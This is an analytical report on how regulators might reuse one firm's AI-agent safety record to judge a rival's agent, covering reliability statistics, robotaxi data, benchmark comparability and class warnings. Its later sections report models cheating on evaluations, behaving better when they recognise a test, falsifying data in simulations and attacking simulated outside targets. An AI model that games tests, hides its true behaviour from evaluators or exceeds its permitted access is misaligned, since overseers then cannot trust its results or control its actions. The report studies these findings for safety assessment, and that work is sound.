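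Firm B will be tempted to choose assumptions that favour its agent, whatever method it uses. Gelman and colleagues raise this concern about drug companies and suggest that companies state their starting assumptions clearly and show reviewers how much these affect the result. The FDA also wants companies to list the sources they excluded and to repeat the analysis with other reasonable assumptions.

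A useful check is to find the value of $k$ at which the decision changes. Suppose a regulator will accept an estimated intervention rate of up to 0.10. A new model with no interventions in 20 runs then passes only if $k$ is below 6.3. Plausible values of $k$ range from about 1 to about 12, so the regulator should ask for more runs before deciding.

These automatic methods offer little protection against rare failures, because a short test is unlikely to contradict the borrowed record. Suppose the regulator starts with an 80% probability that B's agent is as safe as A's, leaking once in a million conversations, and a 20% probability that it leaks once in 50,000. After 5,000 conversations without a leak, the 80% rises only to 81%. B's tests barely check whether the two agents are alike, so the regulator has to base the discount on what it knows about how they were built.

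## Making a cautious claim when a new system is believed to be no worse

Averaging an agent's record with its class's record gives a best estimate of its failure rate. For failures that could ruin a customer or kill someone, a regulator may also want a limit that the rate very probably doesn't exceed. The regulator usually has to set this limit using records that contain no such failures.

### The rule of three

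A system that fails with probability $p$ on each trial has a chance of $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$, of getting through $n$ independent trials without failing. When $pn$ is 3, that chance is about 5%. So after $n$ trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that

$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If Firm B's agent gets through 5,000 test conversations without a leak, B can claim only that it leaks less than once in about 1,700 conversations. To claim less than one leak in a million, B would need three million clean conversations, which would take 23 years at 5,000 every two weeks. Firm A's agent handles a million conversations a year, so A would need three years and would probably replace the model before then. A single leak would raise the number of conversations needed to about 4.7 million.

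The rule also assumes that trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives reasons to doubt this for real software, whose failures often come in clusters. For example, a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again. Successes can be related too, so a million customers asking an agent where their parcel is provide less evidence than a million independent trials would.

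Here, "95% confidence" means that a system over the limit would have had at least a 95% chance of failing by now. It does not mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true. To calculate that probability, the regulator needs a starting belief about the system, and with no failures in the record, the result can depend heavily on that belief.

### Taking the worst conclusion that one's beliefs allow

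An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that few people can justify so much detail about a self-driving car, and that the details they make up can produce dangerous overconfidence. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, works like this:

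1. The assessor states only a belief that she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its engineering goal".
2. Many complete sets of starting probabilities agree with that belief.
3. The assessor finds the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after the test results, and reports that confidence.

Let $p$ be the failure rate that the car must not exceed, $\epsilon$ the much lower rate that its engineers aimed for, and $\theta$ the assessor's confidence that they achieved it. In the worst case, a car that met the goal only just met it, and a car that missed the goal is just over the limit $p$, where its failures are hardest to notice. After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the car is within the limit is at least

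$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Zhao and colleagues used the 2013 fatality rate of American drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, as their limit. By the rule of three, a car needs 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. It needs only 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if she starts out 10% confident. At a starting confidence of about one half, it needs the same mileage as under the rule of three.

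The method requires far more evidence after a failure. With the 90% starting belief, one fatality would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor has to assume the worst case, in which a car that met its goal would almost never kill anyone, so a fatality is strong evidence that the car missed its goal. The company may also redesign the car in response. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that this could make the old data obsolete.

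### Adding a second system

Suppose a company has driven version A of its car for many miles without a fatality and now wants to release version B. It believes that B is no more dangerous than A, but isn't certain. Zhao and colleagues write this no-worse-than claim as

$$P(\text{B's failure rate} \leq \text{A's failure rate}) = \phi$$

If φ is 1, every mile that A has driven counts as a mile for B. In the example, A has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, just enough to support the claim that A is as safe as human drivers, so B wouldn't have to drive at all. But if φ is 0.99, B has to drive about 19 million miles of its own without a fatality. Even with 80% confidence (φ = 0.8), it has to drive about 170 million.

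The worst case now consists of three possibilities. The table shows how A's 69 million miles change their probabilities when φ is 0.8 and the assessor starts out 90% confident that A meets its goal.

| Possibility | Before A's miles | After A's miles |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions are just over the limit | 10% | 5% |
| A is almost perfect and B is just over the limit | 20% | 21% |
| Both versions just meet the goal | 70% | 74% |

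A's miles are evidence against the first possibility, because a car over the limit might well have killed someone by now. They make the second possibility slightly more likely, because a clean record is what an almost perfect version A would produce. Only B's own miles can rule out the second possibility, and B needs a lot of them to bring the combined probability of the first two possibilities down to 5%.

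A longer record for A barely helps. Even if it eliminated the first possibility completely, the confidence in B could rise no higher than

$$\frac{\phi + \theta - 1}{\theta}$$

which is 78% here. For A's record to be enough by itself, φ would have to be at least 0.955. An extremely long record even counts against B. If A had driven ten billion miles without a fatality, B would need about 260 million, because such a record suggests that A is almost perfect rather than merely good, and in the worst case an almost perfect A comes with a dangerous B. This looks perverse, and it depends on a deliberately pessimistic assumption, but it is reasonable to doubt that a rival matches a record that nobody expected.

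It can also seem paradoxical that an assessor who was directly 90% confident that B met the engineering goal would need only 69 million miles from B, with no evidence from A. Zhao and colleagues reply that ignoring what is known about A may be unwise, and that the two calculations start from different beliefs. In the calculation that uses A, the assessor has no direct information about B's design and knows only that B is probably no worse than something that is probably good, which guarantees only 70% confidence before any driving. A company with good evidence about B itself, for example from checking a simple backup system that can stop the car, should therefore present that evidence directly rather than rely only on the comparison with A.

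### The same car in a different season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) does include a direct belief about the new case. Its example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The paper assumes 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 traffic scenarios. It sets φ at 0.9 because difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 9% of the total in the warmer season and 14% in the colder one.

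The claim is that the failure rate is no more than one in 1,000. With 200 clean scenarios from the new season and none from the old, confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old season raises it to about 89.9%, as much as about 120 more from the new season would. Each of those old scenarios is therefore worth roughly an eighth of a new one, but further old scenarios would add less because the benefit levels off. The level it reaches depends on the starting beliefs, not only on the amount of old evidence.

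This is a fairly easy case for borrowing evidence, because the car, its software and the streets all stay the same, and one can count rainy days. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A change of developer may change the software, the training data and the people who respond to alarms all at once, and weather records can't show whether the new combination is any worse.

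### Waymo and Zoox

Robotaxis are a good test of borrowing safety evidence between firms, because one company has a long record and a rival has a short one. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, provides some independent support. It estimates that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles.

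Amazon's Zoox had driven about three million miles when it began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company couldn't test it for millions of miles with a human ready to take over, as Waymo did. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox relied more on simulation and analysis, then checked its predictions against a small fleet on the road.

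Three million miles is too few to show much about serious crashes. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for its own cities, ordinary drivers would average about 0.6 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over that distance, so they would more likely than not have none. Zoox's less serious crashes are more numerous but hard to compare with Waymo's. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March. But companies have to report even trivial contact, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but doesn't say how much safer or how safe its fleet is now.

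The table uses the formula of Zhao and colleagues to show how far Waymo's record could support the claim that Zoox's cars kill no more often than human drivers. It assumes that Waymo's 271.3 million miles included no fatal crash, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven enough miles to test its fatality rate. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three fatalities over that distance. The two columns start from 90% confidence that Waymo's cars are 100 times or 10 times safer than human drivers.

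| φ (confidence that Zoox is no worse than Waymo) | Fatality-free miles Zoox needs, if Waymo's goal is 100 times safer | If Waymo's goal is 10 times safer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 22 million | 52 million |
| 0.90 | 88 million | 123 million |
| 0.80 | 162 million | 205 million |
| 0.50 | 297 million | 354 million |

Unless φ is about 0.96 or higher, Zoox needs many times the three million miles it has driven. With φ at 0.5, it needs more than the 275 million miles that the rule of three would require without any evidence from Waymo.

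### What could justify a value of φ between two firms

A value of 0.5 is a natural starting point, because if an assessor knows nothing that separates two firms' systems, each is equally likely to be the safer one. To justify a higher value, she needs evidence that favours Zoox in particular, and it can't come from Waymo's miles, which the formula already includes.

One reason to believe that Zoox's rate is no higher than Waymo's would be easier roads, as in the study of seasons. If Zoox drove mostly on slow, wide streets, its rate might be lower even if its software were no better. A stronger reason would be a direct comparison in which both companies' software was tested in the same simulated emergencies and Zoox's did at least as well. Comparable rates of minor crashes would also help, because minor crashes are common enough to measure, but Zoox would have to publish its mileage in a form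 that others could match to its crashes. An assessor could also use history, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for $\theta$, by counting how often a newcomer's product turned out to be at least as safe as the market leader's. The robotaxi industry has had too few companies for that count to mean much.

Some evidence suggests that Zoox may be more dangerous than Waymo. In July 2026 Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis after one drove into an active fire scene. It was the company's fourth software recall in about 13 months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Four recalls don't prove that Zoox is more dangerous, because recalls can also be a sign that a company looks for faults and fixes them. But this fault was in Zoox's own software, so no number of Waymo miles would have revealed it.

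Requiring Zoox to be no worse than Waymo is also stricter than necessary, because Zoox could be somewhat worse and still be much safer than human drivers. An assessor might find it easier to defend the belief that Zoox's fatality rate is at most ten times Waymo's. But Waymo's fatality-free miles would then be weaker evidence about Zoox, because even if Waymo's rate is low, Zoox's could be ten times as high.

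Waymo needs a claim of this kind too. Its 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and hardware, so anyone who uses them to judge the newest version assumes that the update didn't make the cars worse. Waymo also tests each new version before release. Its staff can compare the old and new software directly, which makes a high φ much easier to defend within one firm than between two.

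### Is φ just a guess?

One objection is that φ is a guess, so any result calculated from it is also a guess. The table shows that this objection is serious. With the more optimistic goal for Waymo, raising φ from 0.95 to 0.96 cuts the distance Zoox must drive from 22 million miles to almost nothing, and nobody can tell those two levels of confidence apart.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues offer a partial reply, which is to base φ on something measurable, such as the share of difficult scenarios in each season. Their figures of 14% and 9% are a good reason to think that the new season is easier, but don't show why φ should be 0.9 rather than, say, 0.8 or 0.97. The researchers hope to connect φ to a measure of how well test scenarios represent real conditions.

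The broader defence is that every method needs some starting beliefs, and this one needs only a few, which critics can see and dispute. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that the assessor believes only the few statements she began with. The strange worst cases, such as an almost perfect A with a dangerous B, are cautious readings of those statements, not her own beliefs. The paper adds that a worst case calculated for one question, such as whether the rate is under a limit, may be too optimistic for another, such as how many failures to expect.

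That is a good defence of the arithmetic, but the result is not cautious if φ is too high. A regulator should therefore not let the applicant choose φ.

Suppose Firm B claims that its agent leaks less than once in 100,000 conversations, A's agent has had a million without a leak, and the regulator starts out 90% confident that A's agent leaks no more than once in ten million. B then needs about 21,000 clean conversations if φ is 0.95, 97,000 if it is 0.9, and 181,000 if it is 0.8, compared with 300,000 under the rule of three. B has 5,000, too few for any of these values. If B's agent handled as many customers as A's, it would reach 97,000 in about five weeks. The regulator could allow a limited launch for that long, with people checking what the agent sends out, because an agent that leaks once in 100,000 conversations would leak about once in that time.

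## Comparing systems on shared benchmarks

The regulator can quickly compare the two agents using a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Suppose both agents resist 94% of the fraudsters' tricks in one benchmark. B will argue that the equal scores make A's clean year a good guide to how B's agent will behave. Likewise, the EU's code of practice uses benchmark scores as one of its conditions for treating a new model as similar to an older one.

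B's argument needs two things to be true. Across agents, better scores have to go with less harm in use, and the same score has to predict the same harm whichever firm made the agent:

$$E[\text{harm} \mid \text{score, A's agent}] = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{score, B's agent}]$$

A benchmark can meet the first condition and fail the second. If B trained its agent on the test questions and A didn't, B's agent will probably cause more harm than A's when both score 94%.

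Even a fair benchmark has to predict harm very well before equal scores are worth much. Let $r$ be the correlation between agents' scores and their true failure rates. If the relationship is roughly linear, agents with the same score still differ in their failure rates, with a variance of $(1-r^2)\tau^2$ instead of $\tau^2$. A's record was worth at most $k/2$ runs of B's agent, and equal scores raise that to

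$$\frac{k}{2(1-r^2)}$$

In the earlier example of data leaks, $k$ was 10,000, so A's year was worth 5,000 of B's conversations. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.2 would raise that to only 5,200. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly double the original 5,000, and 0.9 would raise it to about 26,000.

### Benchmarks that disagree

The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues included three benchmarks that most of its models could complete. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out, and InjecAgent measures whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in tool results. R-Judge tests how well a model labels records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The table shows how four of the 18 models ranked, where 1 is the safest.

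| Model | Avoiding harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Resisting hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Recognising harmless records (R-Judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| o3-mini | 4 | 6 (tied) | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 15 | 16 | 5 |

Across all 18 models, the published scores give rank correlations of about −0.24 between AgentHarm and InjecAgent, 0.38 between InjecAgent and R-Judge, and 0.02 between AgentHarm and R-Judge. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks measure different behaviours, so these correlations don't make any of them wrong. But because the models rank differently on each benchmark, a firm can often find one on which its agent looks as safe as a rival's.

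The audit also shows how easily results from a few models can mislead. Scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between behaving safely and judging safety. The correlation disappeared when the number of models rose to 18. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A regulator who finds that a benchmark predicts incidents among seven licensed agents should therefore treat that finding with caution.

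A poor scoring rule can also reward a useless model. R-Judge's main score combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.690$$

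Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. On such a test, B could match A's score with an agent that treats every refund request as fraud.

Wang and colleagues found one strong correlation, 0.72 after adjustment for capability, between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test of 19 models. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation suggests that they measure the same thing, not that either measures safety in general. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

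All these figures compare tests with other tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures estimates harm in real use, so the first condition of B's argument remains largely untested. Testing it would require collecting incident rates for many agents in the same way and comparing them with the agents' scores.

Replaying real work may be a better substitute than an invented test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's references to how it would be graded or monitored were almost exactly as frequent in the simulation as in real use, which is some evidence that the simulation was realistic. Firm A could build such a test, but Firm B couldn't build one for its agent because it has no customers'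 conversations to replay.

### Agents that are harmless because they fail

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tried to distinguish caution from incompetence in agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 risky moments from real use of more than 130 apps, such as a payment page appearing when the user only asked to download a song. Each agent had to choose the next action, which could be safe (such as asking the user before paying), unsafe (such as paying) or irrelevant (such as tapping an empty part of the screen). The table shows four of the eight agents.

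| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing relevant | Success on ordinary phone tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 53.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 26.7% |

AutoGLM and Gemini each took the unsafe action about a tenth of the time, so a benchmark that counted only harm would rate them about equally. But AutoGLM took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases and the unsafe one in 9.5%, and did nothing relevant in the rest. If a new version acted as often as Gemini and still chose safely two-thirds of the time when it acted, its rate of unsafe actions would rise from 9.5% to about 24%.

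Across the eight agents, success on ordinary tasks correlated strongly with doing something relevant (0.91) but only weakly with choosing safely among relevant actions (0.24). When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots that showed the agents what was on the phone, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% because the agents could no longer find the button to press.

The study looked at single decisions in Chinese Android apps, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Some of the "nothing relevant" actions may have been reasonable ones the researchers hadn't listed, but counting 98 requests for the user's confirmation as safe raised no agent's safe rate by more than 4.8 percentage points. A shop can avoid most of the problem by asking how often B's agent completes ordinary refunds in the same test, because an agent that blocks every fraudster but also fails most honest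 customers hasn't shown good judgment.

### Why equal scores can mean different things

The second condition, that a score means the same for both firms, can fail if one firm has trained its model on the test. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of hacking ability, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training. It therefore built a private version from 20 security flaws that had become public more recently. The model did well on that version too, but the perfect score alone could not have shown that it would.

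A developer can also fix a model for a particular test without meaning to cheat. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening when OpenAI's external filters were off. After SecureBio, an outside tester, reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. That may be a real improvement, but the test had helped shape the model, so only new requests could show how far the improvement extends.

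A model can also distort the comparison by cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). If A's model cheats and B's doesn't, A's will look more capable than it is. B could then claim that its own model is less capable, and so less dangerous, when the two are equal.

Settings can favour one firm even when both use the same test. Tang and colleagues reran some of the agents with a prompt that let them act without asking first when the user's instruction already gave permission. With the usual prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro took no relevant action 30.0% of the time, against 37.7% for GPT-5.5. With the new prompt, the order reversed, with 46.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34.5% for GPT-5.5. Neither prompt is obviously the right one, so a firm that can choose the prompt may be able to determine which system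 ranks higher.

Many benchmarks use an AI model as the judge, and that judge may score models from its own family more favourably. AgentHarm's official judge comes from OpenAI, which also made six of the models in the audit. When Wang and colleagues had a Gemini model judge refusals instead, its results agreed with the official scores at only 0.69. On the misalignment and jailbreak tests, second judges agreed at 0.97 or better. The low agreement on AgentHarm could reflect favouritism but doesn't prove it, particularly as a refusal isn't quite the same as an uncompleted task.

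A regulator could check for judge bias by having judges from both model families grade the same conversations. Suppose A's judge passes 94% of A's conversations and 90% of B's, while B's judge passes 91% of A's and 93% of B's. A leads by 4 points with one judge and trails by 2 with the other. That 6-point difference is evidence that at least one judge is biased, and people would have to grade a sample to find out which.

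### Evaluation awareness

If evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, differs between developers, it can make a dangerous agent look just like a safer one. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, which happens in a share $w$ of test runs, and otherwise fails at its real rate $q$. Its measured failure rate is

$$(1-w)\,q$$

If A's agent recognises 20% of the tests, passes all of those, and has a real failure rate of 1%, it will fail 0.8% of the tests overall. B's agent will also fail 0.8% if it recognises and passes 60% of them, even though its real failure rate is 2%, twice that of A's agent.

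Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, is meant to make tests harder for the model under test to recognise. Petri is a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and the software around the model under test, following a short description of a scenario. Other models then grade the conversation. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to include more realistic detail and less obvious temptations, and added a filter that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten.

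The researchers tried the changes on ten models, with auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI and judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They counted how often a model voiced suspicion that it was being tested. On Claude models, the new scenarios alone reduced this by 21.7%, the filter alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are median relative reductions, so with both changes, a model that had voiced suspicion in 40% of conversations would typically still do so in about 21%.

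Most models misbehaved about as often as before. That is mildly reassuring, since misbehaviour would probably have risen if suspicion of being tested had been holding the models back. But Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much the changes reduce awareness that a model doesn't voice. Several models also took less unprompted action in the more realistic scenarios, apparently because they missed the subtler temptations. As with the phone agents, less misbehaviour could mean that a model didn't notice the opportunity.

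Models from different developers differ in how often they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's results, Gemini 3 Pro voiced this suspicion more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but much less often than recent Claude models. So if a Claude model and a Gemini model get the same Petri score, the Claude model's score is probably weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

In late 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, GPT-6 Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Apollo believes that such low rates aren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, given its high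 awareness of being tested and the three days Apollo had for testing.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. A model that attacks only targets it correctly recognises as fake would be less dangerous than these results suggest. But this possibility is not very reassuring, because models from other companies have wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated.

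Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarises results from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean the company is losing ground. Other readings are possible, because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour. Still, the same score is weaker evidence of safety for the newer model. This comparison involves only one developer.

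### When rivals test each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models, and both relaxed some external safeguards to allow this. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the models as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Anthropic looked for flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

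PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic concluded OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. Anthropic also found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, and some flattery in both companies' models. The praise is more credible than the criticism, because Anthropic had nothing to gain from saying that a competitor's models were as safe as its own. The criticism may also be right, but a company is likely to test for faults it has already worked on in its own models.

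Later comparisons have used shared tools and outside testers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from the two companies in the same simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. AISI, a government body, then used these tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found no unprompted sabotage. For the hacking exercises, it used its own version of Petri, a tool that Anthropic had created. For Firm B's regulator, this arrangement is better than an exchange between rivals, because the tester sells neither product and can use one method for both.

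### A procedure for comparing two agents

A regulator who wants to compare B's agent with A's could proceed like this:

1. Name the hazard, such as showing one customer's data to another, and choose several tests of that hazard. Report each result separately, alongside the agent's success on harmless versions of the same tasks.
2. Run both models in the same harness, with the same permissions and reasoning effort. Then test each finished product in its own harness, because the shared one may suit one model better.
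3. Keep at least one test unpublished, and replace it once a developer has used its results to fix a model.
4. Have an outside tester do the work on the versions that customers will get. The tester should use judges from more than one family, have people check a sample, and record how often each model suspects a test.
5. Decide before testing how much worse B's agent may be and still count as similar.

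A small test can miss a large difference between two agents. If developer A's agent fails one of 20 runs and developer B's fails four of 20, the difference isn't statistically significant ($p$ = 0.34). Drug regulators avoid this problem by asking whether a new drug is worse than an old one by more than a fixed margin. For agents, the same approach would require the upper limit of a confidence interval for B's failure rate minus A's to fall below the margin.

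Suppose both agents really fail 5% of the runs in a difficult test. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that B's is worse by less than a margin $\Delta$, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times (1.645 + 0.842)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each agent. That is about 235 runs for a margin of five percentage points, which would let through an agent that fails nearly twice as often as A's. A margin of two points takes about 1,470 runs, still far fewer than B's 5,000 test conversations.

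The tester also needs access to A's agent. It can buy the product as any shop can, but it may not be able to see the model's written reasoning unless A agrees, and without that reasoning it can't compare how often the two models suspect a test. Even Apollo, which could see GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's because it couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. Firm A has much less reason to help than OpenAI did, since the comparison is meant to let a competitor use A's record.

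## Deciding when harm from one product should count against the whole class

Firm B wanted Firm A's record to count for its own agent until A's agent leaked customers' addresses in its thirteenth month. Now B would rather be judged alone. The regulator has to decide whether to warn shops only about A's agent or to issue a class warning, which goes on every product of a kind because of evidence about one or some of them. Drug regulators have long experience with such warnings.

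### Class warnings on drugs

In the United States, a drug's manufacturer writes its label and the FDA approves it. When new safety information appears, the FDA can require a change to the label, and can require the same change from every firm with a similar drug. The most serious warnings go in a box at the top of the label. A warning requires reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, but not proof. To extend the warning to a second drug, the FDA also has to judge that the second drug probably shares whatever caused the harm in the first.

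Two drugs may belong to the same class because they act on the same target in the body, such as an enzyme, because their molecules are alike, or because doctors prescribe them for the same condition. These classes overlap but are not identical, so which class the warning should cover depends on what caused the harm.

Suppose a new arthritis drug works by blocking an enzyme. In a trial against an older treatment, 90 of 3,000 patients on the new drug have heart attacks, compared with 60 of 3,000 on the old one. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. No rival manufacturer has run a trial big enough to find the same problem. If blocking the enzyme causes heart attacks, every drug that blocks it needs the warning. If the new drug causes them by raising blood pressure in some other way, only it and chemically similar drugs need the warning. If the older treatment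 protects the heart, the new drug may not be harmful. A short study of whether the rival drugs raise blood pressure would help to separate the first two explanations, and would be far cheaper than repeating the trial for each rival.

Sometimes the evidence about each product is weak but there are many products. Suppose eight drugs for the same condition have each had a small trial, and on average 9 of 300 patients on the drug had a dangerous reaction, against 5 of 300 on a placebo. One such result is weak evidence, but the eight trials together give 72 reactions in 2,400 patients against 40 in 2,400, a difference chance would rarely produce. That is good evidence that some of the drugs are harmful, but not that all eight are. The true rate could be 13 in 300 for four of the drugs and 5 in 300, the same as the placebo, for the other four, and a regulator could hardly tell the two groups apart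 from trials this small. A regulator who warns about all eight is relying on their similarity as well as on the data.

A class can also be too broad. If a high-dose tablet causes strokes in elderly patients, a regulator might put the same warning on a low-dose skin cream with the same ingredient, even though very little of it reaches the blood from the cream. Some patients would refuse a useful treatment. The warning might also last for decades, because few firms would pay for a huge trial to show that an old cream doesn't cause strokes.

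### When a warning is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that B's agent shares the fault in A's, $H$ the harm that a warning would prevent if it does, and $C$ the cost of the warning, which is wasted if B's agent turns out to be sound. Without a warning, the expected loss is $pH$. With one, it is $C$. So the regulator should warn when

$$pH > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose the faulty agent leaks data once in 50,000 conversations. An agent with the same fault that handles a million conversations a year would leak about five times in the next three months. At 80,000 dollars per leak, that would cost 400,000 dollars. Under the proposed warning, shops would have a person check outgoing messages that contain customer data. The checks would cost a shop 30,000 dollars over the three months and stop three-quarters of the leaks. $H$ is therefore 300,000 dollars, and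 the regulator should warn if $p$ is above 10%.

To estimate $p$, the regulator can list the possible causes. If A's agent had always had this fault, it would almost certainly have leaked in its first year, so something probably changed. A's supplier updated the model in month thirteen, and A also changed its harness. B rents the same updated model. The regulator's guesses are as follows.

| Possible cause of A's leak | Probability | Chance that B's agent has the fault if this is the cause | Contribution to $p$ |
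|---|---|---|---|
| The updated model | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| A harness component that other firms also use | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| A's own code or staff | 50% | 2% | 1% |

These add up to 21%, so the expected harm is 63,000 dollars, and the regulator should warn shops about B's agent. If investigators then trace the leak to A's own code, $p$ falls to 2% and the expected harm to 6,000 dollars, so the regulator should withdraw the warning. If they trace it to the model, $p$ rises to 60%.

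The regulator should apply the rule to each group of products separately. Suppose ten agents besides A's are on the market, four on the updated model and six on other models. For the six, only the last two rows of the table matter, so $p$ is 3% and the expected harm is 9,000 dollars each. A warning on all ten would cost 300,000 dollars and prevent an expected 306,000 dollars of harm, so it would be barely worthwhile. A warning on the four alone would cost 120,000 dollars and prevent an expected 252,000. The broad warning passes the test only because the net benefit from warning about the four is larger than the net loss from including the six.

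The result depends heavily on these guesses. If the chance that the update caused the leak were 10% instead of 30%, with the other 20 percentage points assigned to A's own code, $p$ for B's agent would be about 9%, slightly too low to justify a warning. The formula also ignores the effect of one warning on the next. Shops that get a warning every week will stop reading them, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat above $C/H$.

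### Why harm can count more widely than safety

At 21%, the regulator is right to warn about B's agent even though it thinks the agent is probably free of the fault. It could not approve the agent on the same belief if approval required, say, 95% confidence that the fault was absent. A needless warning does much less harm than a bad approval, so a weaker connection between the two products is enough to justify a warning.

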